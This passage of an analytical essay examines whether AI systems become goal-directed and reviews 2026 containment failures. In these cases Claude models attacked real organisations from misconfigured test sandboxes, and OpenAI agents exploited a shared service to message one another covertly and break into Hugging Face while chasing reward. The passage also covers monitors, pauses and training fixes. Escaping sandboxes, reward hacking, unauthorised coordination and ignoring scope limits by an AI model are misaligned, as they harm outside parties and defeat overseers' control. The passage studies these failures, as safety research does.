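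Random error is also fairly easy to remove when a developer can repeat a task. Averaging $E$ independent attempts divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging six attempts would lower the large model's error-incoherence in the table from 60 percent to 20 percent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, but noted that averaging is often impossible when a model acts in the world, because nobody can undo the first attempt before the second.

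The paper drew several critical replies. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting, and that the paper and its accompanying blog post switch between that meaning and the ordinary one. A reader told that larger models are more incoherent may think they are more confused, even though the large model in the table is right more often. One of the paper's researchers replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

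*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't support the conclusion, because a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would predict the same results. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the error-incoherence measure combines three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, a developer who knows only that a model's error-incoherence is 60 percent doesn't know what to fix.

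Mazeika and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. A person can have very stable preferences about holidays and still make a different mistake each time they book a flight. Mazeika and colleagues also combined many answers to find the preference behind them, which hides some of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure.

Neither study measured the consistency that matters most for a limit, which is whether a model's actions within a single attempt work together. Suppose getting round a limit takes five unusual steps. A model that takes each step by accident one time in a hundred, independently of the others, will complete all five about once in ten billion attempts. A second model might pursue something the limit blocks in only one attempt in a thousand, but in those attempts it may take all five steps whenever it sees the opportunity. Its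 behaviour across attempts would still look almost entirely random. The researcher who replied to the critics listed consistency within a single transcript among the things the paper did not cover.

### More capable, or just more trained?

The late version of o3 was more capable than the early one and had more practice at earning reward, so the experiment can't separate these two causes. Krueger's thesis depends on which one is responsible. If capability itself makes systems choose actions for their consequences, a predictor trained only on fixed data should start doing so once it is capable enough. If reward is the cause, developers could avoid much of the problem by not training systems on the results of their actions, as Bengio's group proposes.

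Researchers could separate the effects of model size and reinforcement learning by comparing models of increasing size trained only to predict text, then giving each the same amount of reinforcement learning. If sensitivity to the grader increased with size before any reinforcement learning, that would support the strong thesis. If it appeared only afterwards, rationality would look more like a design choice. If larger models developed it with less reinforcement learning, both factors would be contributing, and a developer could not assume that a training method that was safe for a small model would be safe for a large one.

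The existing evidence fits reward as an explanation for goal-directedness better than it fits capability alone. Reward-seeking rose during a training run that rewarded results, and rose further in models that learned to cheat. Beneficial training reduced it with no obvious loss of capability. None of this evidence comes from a system like the bird classifier, whose training never depends on the effects of its answers. But it weakens Drexler's hope that a developer can train a system on many tasks and keep its aims within each one, because a habit of working out what the grader will reward can carry over between tasks.

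A reward-seeker may respect a limit for as long as it expects to lose reward by breaking it. The promise test shows how weak such a limit can be. The editing tool remained available throughout, and only the model's promise restricted its use. Whether the late version of o3 kept that promise depended mainly on what it believed about its grader. If the supervisor had removed the tool instead of asking for a promise, those beliefs would have mattered only if the model could find another way to edit the file.

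## What the containment failures of 2026 show

A limit on an AI system, such as a missing tool or a sealed room, must still let the system do its work. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012), a paper about oracles, which are isolated AIs that only answer questions. An oracle has to give answers to be useful, but it can affect the world through any answer that somebody acts on.

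Suppose engineers ask an isolated AI about a bridge. If it may only answer yes or no to "Will this design hold?", it can send just one bit, but the engineers still have to design the bridge. Letting it send back a complete design would save them months of work, but the file might contain a million bits, and they couldn't check what each one is for.

An AI agent that writes software has to run programs, install other people's code and read the results. Developers therefore put it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what its actions can affect, with openings for the data it needs to send and receive. During 2026, several models under test reached real outside systems from sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated.

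### Four tests with an open connection

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September. In each test, the model had to attack a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected. The instructions didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

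| Model | What it did | What it made of its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a login from one of them to enter a real company's database | Mostly called everything a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
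| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated parties' systems | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

Anthropic first treated these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. The September assessment withdrew that explanation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

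Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

The sandbox leak is an example of the first of the three causes, a badly built limit. Mythos 5 needed little ingenuity to get out. It reached the internet around its 30th action and then took more than 1,800 others. Those later actions involved reasoning, since the model tried many ways to register an account before it could publish its package, but by then no working barrier separated it from the outside world.

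In another case that year, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July incident began while its agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which also asks for flags. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other, but they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal service that could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. They used it to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested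 the sandbox beforehand, but during these tests it wasn't running the monitors it used elsewhere to read models' reasoning.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

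Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they got the flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer rather than to find answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. They were seeking reward, but their false belief about the scorer led them to carry out an attack that gained them nothing.

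OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and readily adopting other agents' goals. Unauthorised communication often began when an agent left itself a note as external memory and other agents found it. OpenAI has better evidence for this than it has about the robot that may have stored information in its arms, because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

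All three causes contributed to this leak. The shared service was a gap in the limit, although it is a little harsh to call the limit badly built when the flaws were unknown. Training contributed too. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common during one training run that fed into the main model, and that reward had reinforced the probing. The agents also reasoned their way past the limit by combining several flaws, dividing up the work and changing their plans when something failed. An ordinary program running in the same sandbox would not have found the gap, so this leak is some evidence for convergent rationality.

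OpenAI also unintentionally tested whether the agents could get around new restrictions. In early July, the agents crashed the shared service through heavy use. Staff blocked a route that agents had used to gain extra privileges, then rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages. By July 8, agents in the new round of tests had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. Unlike training, a test doesn't reward a model and adjust it, so the agents must have found these workarounds by applying what they already knew. This looks more like pursuing a goal than repeating a learned trick. The evidence is imperfect, because the model had already practiced with the same service in training and may have learned where to look.

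Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a simple picture of rational score-seeking. Wijk and colleagues found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were meant to work together. If the willingness to make sacrifices came from the same training, the agents were applying a cooperative habit where they shouldn't have. Other agents read the message board, decided that the attack was wrong and left.

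A later escape is harder to classify. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 an internal research model found a gap in a restricted training environment, and that the mechanism for stopping it failed. A model in training can find a gap by reasoning or by repeated trial and reward, and the escape alone doesn't show which happened.

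### Mistakes by the builders, or what the thesis predicts?

On one reading, these were configuration errors, and the models just carried on with their tasks. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes roughly this view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, which calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". McKerchar thinks established security practice still decides the outcome, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Anthropic agrees that its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked. The models were also at least partly doing what people had asked, since their instructions were to break into something.

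The other reading is that the thesis predicts this determined pursuit of a task. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, considers the incident more than halfway to a full AI takeover because of its scale and the agents' ambition. A commenter on the essay says that the system tries very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator can become useful for that. The commenter means this as a simpler alternative to "rogue agency", but it is close to Omohundro's account of instrumental goals.

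The two readings differ mainly over what would happen next time. If a model used an opening in its containment because it misunderstood where it was, correcting the misunderstanding should stop it. Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target was real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

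This is evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 made an innocent mistake. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a false assumption about its permissions seems to explain part of what it did.

Another experiment makes Mythos 5 look less like a consistent planner. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were part of the task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since. A system that weighed consequences carefully would give the rule the same weight three turns later. Anthropic suspects that the model continues mainly because it has already started.

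Changing the instructions made a large difference at OpenAI too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. A model with a firm goal of getting out shouldn't be so easy to discourage. But ChatGPT's instructions may also have changed what the model expected a grader to reward, and the test doesn't separate that explanation from the lack of a firm goal.

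The thesis also holds that more capable systems should be harder to contain. Anthropic tested several models on simulated versions of the incidents. One simulation was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and another was a set of ordinary programming tasks that couldn't be completed from inside the sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in the programming tasks |
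|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of these models but never tried to leave the sandbox, which suggests that capability alone did not drive the behaviour. Training seems to matter more. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. This fits the evidence that models become goal-directed because of reward more than capability alone.

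Anthropic's automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated, and they might behave better or worse in a real system. The models also differ in both capability and training, so the table can't show the effect of capability alone.

That experiment would best distinguish the two readings. If more capable models with identical training escaped more often from sandboxes of the same quality, that would support the thesis. The support would be stronger if they kept collecting access and credentials after they had finished their tasks and knew they had passed. If escape attempts disappeared once the model could report that a task was impossible and receive full credit, the main cause would be how developers set and score tasks. Neither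 these experiments nor the studies of reward-seeking could show whether a system like the bird classifier would become an agent.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said its new safeguards weren't a reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It had also judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own rules required a pause at that level.

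OpenAI also began monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also adding training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

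The September escape happened after OpenAI had announced these changes. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, until October 1. In the meantime, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further changes. Frontier training now has no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

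These measures have the kind of drawback that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described. A model that trains without the live internet gets less practice at using it, which its users will want it to do. Another safeguard requires extra compute, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were good enough to continue without a pause. It has since added monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside partners must meet new requirements before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. The company has also removed or repaired training tasks that rewarded bad behaviour.

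Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. It now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and that they probably didn't cause the laziness.
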